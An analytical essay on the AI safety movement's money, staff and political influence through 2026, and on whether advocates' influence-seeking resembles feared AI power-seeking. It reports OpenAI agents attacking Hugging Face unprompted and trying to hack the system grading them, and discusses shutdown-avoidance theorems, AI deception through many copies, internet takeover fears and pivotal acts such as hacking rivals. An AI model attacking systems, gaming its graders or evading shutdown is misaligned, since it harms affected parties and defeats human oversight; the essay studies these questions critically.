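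Public First's independence from Anthropic matters most if the company and the rest of the safety movement want different laws, as they did in October over Anthropic's draft bill. Public First could show its independence by supporting a candidate whose bill Anthropic opposed. Until it faces such a choice, candidates have reason to wonder whether they must agree with Anthropic to get Public First's support.

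Another objection is that election spending could make AI safety a partisan cause. Public First tried to avoid this by backing Republicans, but most of them lost, so its new allies in Congress are mainly Democrats. Senate bills usually need 60 votes to pass, as Leading the Future pointed out to Curi, so Republicans have a say even when Democrats control the chamber. The populists were less concerned about partisan balance. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, urged Democrats to seize the issue because Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion. Some Democrats objected instead that attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

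Many ads from AI groups did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad from Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another ad praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Quartz described a Public First ad that did mention AI, telling New Jersey voters that Representative Josh Gottheimer could make sure AI "serves us, not the other way around", so the unsigned blog Parallax went too far when it complained that neither side's ads mentioned AI.

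Groups that spend on elections to influence AI policy have a practical reason to run ads about other issues. A survey cited by Rogelberg ranked AI 29th among 39 issues by importance to voters, and Carson acknowledged to NBC that AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind. But a group that wins with ads about Donald Trump can't claim that voters endorsed its views on AI, and the winner may owe the group a favor that few voters know about. This objection is stronger against safety advocates than against ordinary lobbyists, because many advocates say the public should decide how much risk from AI to accept.

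Safety donors also use a method they condemn in the industry. Both sides take very large donations from people who made fortunes in technology, and both try to make politicians think about what a super PAC might do to them. Lasher's victory speech suggests how this looks to a politician who shares the safety side's aims but not its funding.

### Would industry money have gone unopposed?

Donors on the safety side reply that staying out would have left the industry's spending unopposed. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He did not want a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, cryptocurrency money shaped most candidates' positions on regulation. If politicians are afraid to speak because a rich and ruthless group will attack them, he said, "that motivates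 me to step in".

The need to offset the AI industry's spending is a strong argument for defending Bores, whom the industry attacked first, but a weaker one for most of Public First's other races. Kovacevich said in June that New York's was the only election so far in which the two sides had fought over the same seat. Elsewhere, Public First often helped candidates who faced no AI industry spending, so it had nothing to offset.

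A defender can answer that Public First was trying to influence other politicians as well as these races. Lawmakers deciding whether to support a strict AI bill want to know that somebody will help them if the industry retaliates, and a group that spends only after an attack may look unreliable. Kovacevich agreed that both networks were partly sending signals to other politicians, but he thought Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's work on AI legislation. If he is right, each side's spending gave the other a reason to raise more.

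The industry held back later in the year. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Safety donors may have contributed to this restraint by showing that the industry's targets would have money too.

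Other pressures were at least as strong. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers. Voters sided with the industry on only one of 41 local ballot measures about the centers. Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because OpenAI's employees revolted, Curi reported. That gift would have been larger than the amount safety groups spent trying to elect Bores.

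## How much influence advocates gained between 2015 and 2026

Suppose a foundation pays to train a lawyer, the lawyer gets a job with a senator, the senator adds a clause to a bill, and the clause stops a company from releasing a dangerous model. These steps represent four levels of influence: resources, positions, changed decisions and reduced risk. Many trained lawyers never get such a job and many clauses have no effect, so a gain at one level does not prove a gain at the next, although people often treat it as proof.

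Estimates of advocates' influence become less certain as they move from funding to jobs, then to decisions, and finally to risk. Foundations publish most of their grants, so anyone can roughly add up the money. Job titles are also public, but deciding who counts as an AI safety advocate takes judgment. Claiming that advocates changed a decision requires estimating what would have happened without them. Claiming that the decision reduced risk also requires estimating its effect on the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened and might never have happened anyway.

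### Money

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research, a large sum for the field at the time. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, over 100 times Musk's gift. These figures cover technical research, security, and bringing new people into the field. In August 2026 the foundation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

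Coefficient Giving also approves grants much faster than it used to. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, it approved $10 million for an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away, which is a good reason to hurry, but grants made this quickly are weaker evidence that the money is well spent.

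Older totals are hard to reconcile with these figures. Longterm Wiki (2026) lists $336 million in AI safety grants from the foundation from 2017 to 2024, which would mean half the money came in 2024. Justen's count of more than $530 million is barely above the commitments for 2024 and 2025 combined. The counts probably differ in which grants they include and whether they record promises or payments.

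Other funders are growing too. A tally on the Effective Altruism Forum lists nearly $1.8 billion in expected AI safety giving for 2026, although this counts some money more than once as it passes from one fund to another. About $250 million of the total would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

Anthropic's listing created much more wealth. Nolan reported that the company's market value fell within nine days from about $1.76 trillion at the first close to nearer $1 trillion. The 5% of its stock that Anthropic contributed to a public benefit fund would have been worth about $88 billion on the first day and about $50 billion at the lower price, which is still 50 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. It is unknown how much of this wealth will fund AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a wave of new donations but doesn't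 know how large it will be or when it will come.

### Staff and positions

According to the best-known estimate, also from the Effective Altruism Forum, the number of people working full-time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar work. The author found organizations with the help of an AI research tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

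Readers who worked at some of these organizations corrected the figures in both directions. One, from a research center at Berkeley, thought it had about 18 technical safety staff, not 10. Another, from a center at Cambridge, thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. The count of company employees is even less certain. The estimate includes 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, but Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts OpenAI's safety staff at around 200. It cites a count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who found about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. Using Olson's count would add more than 250 people to the estimated size of the field, but it is unclear what she counted as safety work.

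A commenter on LessWrong estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of effective altruism's AI safety workforce, weighted by talent. The commenter had kept spreadsheets of organizations and their safety staff over several years and checked the figure with other people. A simple count of full-time employees put Anthropic's share even higher, but the commenter thought this was an overcount. Another participant doubted the estimate, especially if it included people in non-technical jobs, and thought Anthropic's leaders had very different views from most effective altruists who work on AI safety.

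The 55% estimate is hard to reconcile with the other counts. If OpenAI has about 200 of the 373 people Olson counted, Anthropic can have at most about 170, which is well under a fifth of the field. The estimate must depend on excluding people who aren't effective altruists, on counting more of Anthropic's staff as safety workers, or on the commenter's unpublished weights for talent.

The evidence is better for a weaker claim, that Anthropic employs an unusually large share of the most experienced technical safety researchers. In a related discussion, someone who hires for METR named 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked on safety elsewhere, and expected to be wrong about two of them. They thought only two or three of METR's staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before. Another commenter disagreed and named more than a dozen METR employees with long histories in the field,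 so even people who know one another disagree about who counts as an experienced safety researcher.

If a large part of the movement's talent works for Anthropic, that is evidence both that the movement has influence inside the company and that the company has influence over the movement.

Advocates have lost important positions as well as gained them. They lost their seats on OpenAI's board in 2023, and the US government changed the purpose of its AI safety institute in 2025. But some people who already held senior posts have come to share advocates' concerns. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition by employees of frontier companies. Pachocki's signature shows that advocates' ideas reached the top of OpenAI without anyone from the movement having to take his job.

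### Six decisions

Advocates tried to influence each of the decisions below, with mixed results.

| Decision | What happened | What advocates probably added |
|---|---|---|
| National AI safety institutes | Britain and the US announced them in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025 | In Britain, much of the focus on catastrophic risk |
| California's SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | The bill itself, but no law |
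| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Experts published it in July 2025; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused | Part of the text on severe risks |
| California's SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Probably the law's existence |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025 | A modest addition to California's rules |
| Federal override of state AI laws | The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws in July 2025, and Congress had passed no replacement by early December 2026 | Little in 2025, perhaps more in 2026 |

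In Britain, advocates seem to have changed an institution's purpose. In April 2023, the government announced the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute, emphasizing the need to build Britain's own AI capability. The taskforce turned to studying severe risks after Ian Hogarth took charge that summer. Other factors also encouraged this shift, including ChatGPT's success and a prime minister who wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, but a different chair could easily have spent the money on computing power for British companies.

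SB 1047 probably would not have existed without the movement, since groups that work on catastrophic risk sponsored it. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He also asked a group of experts to propose something better, and their report shaped SB 53. The failed bill therefore helped to produce a law, so counting it only as a loss would understate the movement's influence.

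Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53, in a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted. That may be true, but the groups that campaigned for the bill, the experts, Newsom and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, could each say that it would not have passed without them, and all of them could be right. If every organization counts SB 53 as its own achievement, the combined total will be several times the influence the movement had.

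SB 53 also shows that changing a decision can do little to reduce risk. The law makes developers publish and follow safety plans, but they write those plans themselves. Anthropic complied by using the separate framework that Calvin considers weaker than the company's voluntary policy. New York's law then added less than the long political fight over it would lead one to expect, because the largest developers already had to comply with California's. Its main additions are a new state office and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

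The EU code is the text most directly linked to an advocate. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired one of the groups that drafted its safety chapter. The EU's AI Act already required a code, so Bengio's contribution was the difference between this chapter and the one another expert would have produced.

Safety groups can claim the least credit for the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws, which state officials, child safety campaigners and musicians had also opposed. Attempts to override state laws continued after the vote. President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the White House proposed a national framework to replace them. In July 2026, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as not enacted (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

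In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, which safety advocates wanted. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Because the draft had so many opponents, its troubles are weak evidence of how much power safety groups had. The audits are better evidence of their influence, because unions and consumer groups had not been the main people asking for them.

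### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his call for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

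He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He did not ask anyone to halt training.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly supported him, though Hassabis thought the details needed work. According to 吕, Altman also promised that OpenAI would complete a safety plan before any large training experiment likely to make its models much more capable. Opponents included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the investor David Sacks and Trump. Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly made his promise to prevent a slowdown during a call with Trump at a conference. The AI scientist Yann LeCun recalled that in 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company had held back the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous. LeCun had laughed at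 that decision and thought people should laugh again.

Commercial interests fit this division fairly well. A slowdown would leave Huang with unsold chips, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. But that would mean Altman and Musk were behind Anthropic, and a company that is behind has the most to lose if everyone slows down together. Their support is therefore harder to explain by self-interest than Amodei's, unless they expected that no slowdown would follow.

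Seventeen days later, the White House responded with a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed it and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord provided for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and mentioned possible future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

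Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31, the accord's first deadline. By the end of January, they would set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

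Amodei's first step has therefore made real progress, but his second has made little because none of the deadlines limits how fast anyone may develop more capable models. Anthropic announced its own delays in November, but they bind no other company. The third step failed almost immediately, at least with this president. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had ruled out working with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

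McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had already become more willing to regulate AI by mid-September, but had no quick way to do it. The November elections strengthened supporters of regulation, but the main obstacle remained. Any bill must still survive a veto by a president who prefers light rules, as Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard and tougher oversight were now possible.

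### Incidents, data centers and who gets the credit

The timing suggests that AI safety failures, more than a decade of advocacy, led to the action taken in autumn 2026. In 2025, Coefficient Giving doubled its AI safety commitments, yet the US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name and the House of Representatives voted to ban state AI laws. The companies' leaders and the White House acted in September 2026, weeks after the public learned what OpenAI's agents had done. Basu described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei also explained his change of mind by citing events, not anyone's campaign.

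Voters' anger about data centers would also have helped candidates who promised to regulate AI, even if nobody had warned that AI could cause extinction. A safety group that backed such a candidate could easily credit its own work for support that came from this anger.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to separate advocates' influence from the effect of outside events in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that governments act when a problem becomes urgent, politics allows a response, and somebody has a proposal ready. Accidents and elections usually determine when this happens. People who have worked on an issue for years have more influence over what the government then does.

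The accord fits Kingdon's account. Anger about data centers by itself leads to limits on construction, which most of the local ballot measures proposed. The ideas for outside evaluators, technical controls and board reviews came from people who had spent years thinking about how to supervise AI developers. Advocates also helped explain the Hugging Face attack. METR investigated it, as did Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that Coefficient Giving has funded. Without the investigators, people might have dismissed the attack as an ordinary security failure. These contributions are probably the best evidence that the movement influenced the events of 2026, though a government facing such an attack might have thought of audits anyway, as governments have for banks.

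### Did advocates speed AI up?

Some critics inside the AI safety movement think its largest effect was to help create the AI race that it now wants to slow, because its members and donors helped start the leading companies. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with roots in effective altruism, also encouraged talented engineers to work at Anthropic.

Defenders of the safety movement can argue that much AI progress would have happened anyway. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 without the movement's help, and Google had the money to develop it. The strongest opposing estimate is one critic's guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by a few years, and the movement would be responsible for only part of that.

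Even if the guess is right, the harm depends on when the lost time would have been useful. Amodei believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. If advocates made every stage of development arrive earlier by the same amount, researchers would still have as long as before to study powerful models. Governments and the public would have less time to prepare, which is a loss, but perhaps a smaller one than losing research time.

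The harm is greater if advocates also shortened the last stage, between models that are worth studying and models that are dangerous. More companies at the frontier, with more money and stronger rivals, would probably get through that stage faster. Nobody has measured how much of the present speed is due to the movement. But Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he said this was happening at Anthropic, among other places.

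The same uncertainty applies to the financial figures. When Anthropic's share price rises, its founders and staff can give more to AI safety, but the rise also usually means that investors expect the company to build and sell more powerful AI. A billion dollars donated from that wealth could fund research that prevents a disaster, or it could be too little to offset the faster AI development that generated the wealth. It is impossible to determine which by counting grants, jobs or laws.

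## Whether seeking influence resembles the power-seeking feared in AI

AI safety advocates fear that a very capable AI would gather power almost regardless of its goal, because power helps with most goals. Advocates have gathered money, posts and votes for the same reason. Critics, including some inside the movement, think the warning also describes the advocates' own behavior. Whether the critics are right depends on exactly what advocates predict about AI and how well that prediction fits people.

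### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect themselves from damage and their goals from modification. He called these tendencies drives and thought they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

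The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with something else. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five such goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

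Even a modest goal could lead an AI to acquire resources endlessly. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI has no other use for the resources.

Bostrom also limited the thesis. An agent facing others of similar power may find that acquiring more power isn't worthwhile, and he thought nobody fully understood how such rivalry would change its reasoning. The thesis applies most strongly to a single AI that nobody can seriously oppose.

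### What the theorems prove

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. In their model, an agent moves between states, each of which gives it some reward, and it values later rewards less than earlier ones. They defined the power of a state *s* as:

**Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]**

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts it because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

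Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have more power under most rewards, and that moving toward such states is usually the best choice. To see what "most" means here, suppose an agent can shut itself down or carry on, and carrying on lets it choose between outcomes A and B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six different orders. Shutting down is best in two of them, and carrying on is best in the other four. If carrying on led to nine possible outcomes instead of two, shutting down would be best in only a tenth of the orders.

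The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it supports fears of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three claims that people tend to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

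Only the last claim would justify the fear, and it is much harder to establish than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Thorstad raised three objections to using Turner's theorem to support that last claim. First, the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do to save the whales. Second, engineers might get around the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep forever but can never leave. By Turner's way of counting, most agents would choose to go there. Third, if a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, then counting states doesn't predict what it will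 do.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about a trained agent by shuffling its rewards. One could shuffle Thorstad's own values so that he preferred robbing an old lady to helping her across the street, but it isn't luck that he doesn't have those values. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argued that such models depict AI as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't.

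These are good objections to the theorem, and they mean that anyone predicting a catastrophe needs evidence about how developers actually train AI. Thorstad's evidence on that point is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model that gives the right answer in conversation may still behave badly when it works alone, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could have predicted that attack by asking a chatbot moral questions, though it fell far short of disempowering humanity.

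### A movement with one overriding goal

Bostrom's five instrumental goals match much of what advocates have done:

| Instrumental goal | What advocates have done |
|---|---|
| More resources | Raised money, including the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 |
| Better technology | Built frontier models, partly in order to study them |
| Greater intelligence | Paid for research on how AI works and when it may become dangerous |
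| Survival | Argued that a careful company has to stay in the race to do any good |
| Unchanged goals | Preferred to hire and fund people who share their worry |

A hospital or a church could fill in the same table, since any organization that wants to achieve something needs money, staff and a way to keep its purpose. The table is evidence that power helps advocates and that they pursue it, but not that they would pursue it without limit. That depends on what else they care about and on who can stop them.

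### Ngo's argument

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo asked whether the AI safety movement pursues power more than other movements do. He called a group structurally power-seeking if it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He left motives out of the definition because outsiders can't easily check them, and because people who want power for good reasons often do the same things as people who want it for themselves.

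His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and trying to control how AI's values are shaped. He also listed favoring people worried about AI for jobs and grants, keeping research and models secret, and recruiting high school and college students.

Ngo acknowledged that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power, but he thought the AI safety movement did more of it than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and people who ask how to get better results soon think of getting more power. They feel an unusual sense of urgency and responsibility, and many believe that the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody must have a central plan. They also focus on elites with similar motives, partly because of the movement's youth, its abstract concerns, and who founded it. Transformer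 has since argued that a broader base may be the only way for the movement to get what it wants.

Ngo also claimed that groups that gain power provoke resistance. He cited public criticism of developers who withheld their models and of billionaires who funded the field, and journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy. AI ethics researchers had asked whose values AI would follow. Supporters of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, had helped form a movement for faster development.

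People often react this way whatever reasons the group gives. They look at who would gain power, and Ngo considered this a useful habit because arguments are often excuses for taking power. He did not advise advocates to avoid all bad publicity, since trying to avoid it can do more harm than the publicity itself. But damage to a reputation accumulates, and an "us against them" feeling makes it harder for either side to find out what is true.

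Events since 2024 support his view, including the local votes against data centers and the accusations of regulatory capture against Anthropic. In *The Flood*, Leicht warned that new money for AI safety will provoke opponents if it flows too narrowly and visibly. He observed that high-profile spending by the industry had recently led candidates to avoid commenting on AI.

Ngo also predicted that strategies based on power would become riskier, with more to gain and more to lose. People who took advanced AI seriously early could gain influence that would become far more valuable later. As others realized that control over AI is an important kind of power, people extremely good at winning power struggles would compete for it. The AI industry's super PAC network, which began a little over a year later, suggests he was right.

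He gave three pieces of advice:

- **Legitimacy.** Advocates should do more to inform the public and to create mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. Others have since built this into rules for people who hold power.
- **Competence.** Advocates should care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events. The dangers will become easier to see, so more people will come to worry without anyone choosing them for it.
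- **Not trying to "ensure" a good outcome.** Someone who thinks this is their job has to control everybody who might spoil the plan. The attempt provokes resistance, which makes them more worried and leads them to seek still more control.

Ngo thought the last of these might matter most in practice. He said perhaps not even the US president should take on such a job, and that advocates should instead do things that make a good outcome more likely if the rest of the world cooperates. When a reader asked for specifics, he suggested designing a proposal that leaves perhaps a fifth of the work to other people and trusting them to do it.

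Jakub Pachocki's support for a slower pace is some evidence for the advice on competence. But being good at running an AI company includes being good at building more capable AI, so a very able executive who started worrying a year too late could do more damage than a mediocre one.

### Replies to Ngo

One reader objected that Ngo's definition would cover a woman who goes to a networking event hoping to get a job in housing policy. Most people would find it absurd to call that power-seeking. Ngo answered that one event is trivial, just as one grain of sand isn't a heap, but that someone who takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find is seeking power. He was describing that kind of pattern.

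The answer resolves the problem with Ngo's definition, but his comparison with other groups remains doubtful because he has no way to measure how much power each one seeks. Another reader asked whether the AI safety movement sought more power than the Sierra Club, an environmental group, or the Fabian Society, which spent decades working to make Britain socialist. Ngo replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups, not all, and that movements differ in too many ways to compare easily. His three reasons make the claim plausible, but neither he nor his critics supported their position with numbers.

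Other readers pointed out that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any safety group and stood to benefit if safety groups had less. He added a note about his job after readers complained that he hadn't disclosed it. He also wrote that AI companies were strongly power-seeking too, but that people already expected this of them. His employment was a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. He has since resigned from OpenAI, according to the podcast Manifold.

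He treated the movement and the companies as separate, which is the harder problem. In a comment elsewhere, Ngo described Anthropic as now implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership center of effective altruism. If so, the public's suspicion of companies extends to the movement, and advocates can't avoid it just by behaving more modestly than a company would.

The objection that most limits Ngo's advice came from a reviewer who reread the post about two years later and accepted its facts but scored it zero. The reviewer thought that any issue that becomes prominent in American politics now divides the parties, and that only deep changes to the electoral system, such as proportional voting, would prevent this. Advocates who want laws need the public to care about AI, so they have to accept some polarization however cooperative they are.

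The reviewer gave no data. Republicans have not united against AI safety so far, as the letter from Trump loyalists showed. But Public First backed candidates of both parties and still ended up with mainly Democratic allies. The reviewer is probably right that restraint can't keep AI out of party politics, but restraint can still affect whether advocates have the trust of people who would otherwise agree with them.

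*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to Ngo on the movement's norms, rejected his approach more completely and proposed working with money and power instead of hoping that better norms would solve the problem. That may be unavoidable in a field where companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars, but Ngo had told advocates to expect resistance when they gained power, and had never told them to do without it.

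### How far people resemble the AI they fear

An AI that pursued one goal regardless of the harm would be unlike nearly every person. Advocates want to reduce risk, but they also want friends, a good reputation and a clear conscience, and these other goals keep most of them from doing terrible things to reduce it. Groups can be more single-minded than their members. A movement that hires people because they share one worry loses some of the variety of goals that restrains individuals, and people who disagree with a plan may leave instead of objecting. Companies have other goals too, but these, such as earning revenue and beating rivals, often give them more reasons to seek power.

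Bostrom expected an AI to resist changes to its final goals, because it would be unlikely to achieve them once it stopped wanting them. He noted that people often let their goals change. Someone who doesn't like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. This makes people easier to correct than a machine with fixed goals, but it also creates a danger that the machine wouldn't pose. An advocate who seeks a post to reduce risk can gradually stop caring about that goal and still keep the post.

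Institutions can resist correction even when no one person could. The staff and investors who restored Altman at OpenAI had different reasons, and no one person had to plan the company's self-preservation. Anthropic likewise dropped its unilateral commitments to stop. In both cases, the people with the most reason to prevent a halt were also well placed to prevent it.

People also fear that an AI would deceive them, because one that meant to take control would do better to hide its intention until nobody could stop it. Some advocates have hidden their plans too. A RAND researcher asked people to keep his licensing plan off the public internet, and OpenAI's directors concealed their plan to remove Altman. Human groups struggle to keep secrets for long, though, because members quarrel, resign, testify in court and talk to journalists. An AI could work through thousands of copies of itself,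 and nobody knows whether any of them would inform on the others.

People also gain power slowly enough for others to react. Politico was investigating the Horizon fellowships about a year after the program began, and the movement took more than a decade to build its present wealth. But Amodei fears that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. A company that uses AI to develop better AI gains some of that speed, which leaves others less time to react to the people who run it.

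The largest difference is that advocates can't escape their dependence on donors, employees, voters, courts and suppliers, any of whom can refuse them. Voters in Oregon rejected Carrick Flynn, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Advocates also have rivals of similar or greater power, and Bostrom thought that acquiring resources without limit might not be worthwhile in that situation.

All of these differences would shrink if a small group controlled an AI far more capable than anyone else's. The group would need fewer employees who might object or leak, and it could act before others understood what it was doing. Its members would still have human motives, but they would face few of the limits that make those motives tolerable in politics.

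### Planning a pivotal act

Some people worried about AI have proposed that the first team to build a safe AGI should use it to forcibly shut down every other AGI project, a step they call a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that merely intending to do this makes a team more dangerous. The methods he had in mind included hacking rivals' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, flooding the media with campaigns against them, and threatening to do such things.

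Critch largely accepts the proposal's premises that AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully, and that if one team builds a safe AGI but the world lets the other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the safe team must therefore attack the rest. He thinks that before the team reaches AGI, it will probably have surprising systems that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. He would support giving humanity a way to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it.

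Such a plan does harm long before anyone acts on it. The team behind it has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions become reluctant to work with the team. As the team grows, its members start to suspect one another of disloyalty. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves. Staff who leave tell other companies about the plan, and employees there begin to fear for their own safety and work faster.

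One reader replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favor pivotal acts mostly agree that governments should handle the problem, but doubt that anyone can persuade them to. Events in 2026 partly support Critch, since the attack on Hugging Face helped bring about the White House accord, but the accord is voluntary. Even someone who expects regulation to fail has to weigh the downsides Critch described, because a team would face them whether or not governments acted.

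In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. This would require more coordination than a single act by one team, but carry less extreme risk.

In 2022 Critch was relieved that the leading companies did not seem to share the pivotal-act philosophy. CA23 now thinks Anthropic is in effect preparing for such an act. If Anthropic's rivals believe this, they have a reason to hurry even if CA23 is wrong.

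### Wanting control over the future

Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, examined why people who fear AI are drawn to so much control in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays. He traced it to an outlook he calls deep atheism. People with this outlook, of whom Eliezer Yudkowsky is his main example, trust neither nature nor intelligence to produce anything good by itself, so they think somebody has to steer the future.

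Safety advocates' distrust of AI tends to extend to people. If an AI would ruin the future by pursuing slightly wrong values with enough power, a human might too. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning pushes people toward regarding more and more of the people around them as "misaligned". The founding of OpenAI and then of Anthropic fits this pattern.

In "When 'yang' goes wrong" (yang is his word for active control), Carlsmith observed that advocates who believe every sufficiently intelligent agent seeks power can end up insulting AI in terms that apply to themselves. If they are right about such agents, the only thing wrong with the AI is that its goals aren't ours. He quoted an older essay by Scott Alexander, who wanted to install a "Gardener" over the whole universe to end destructive competition, but admitted that central control risks producing a Stalin.

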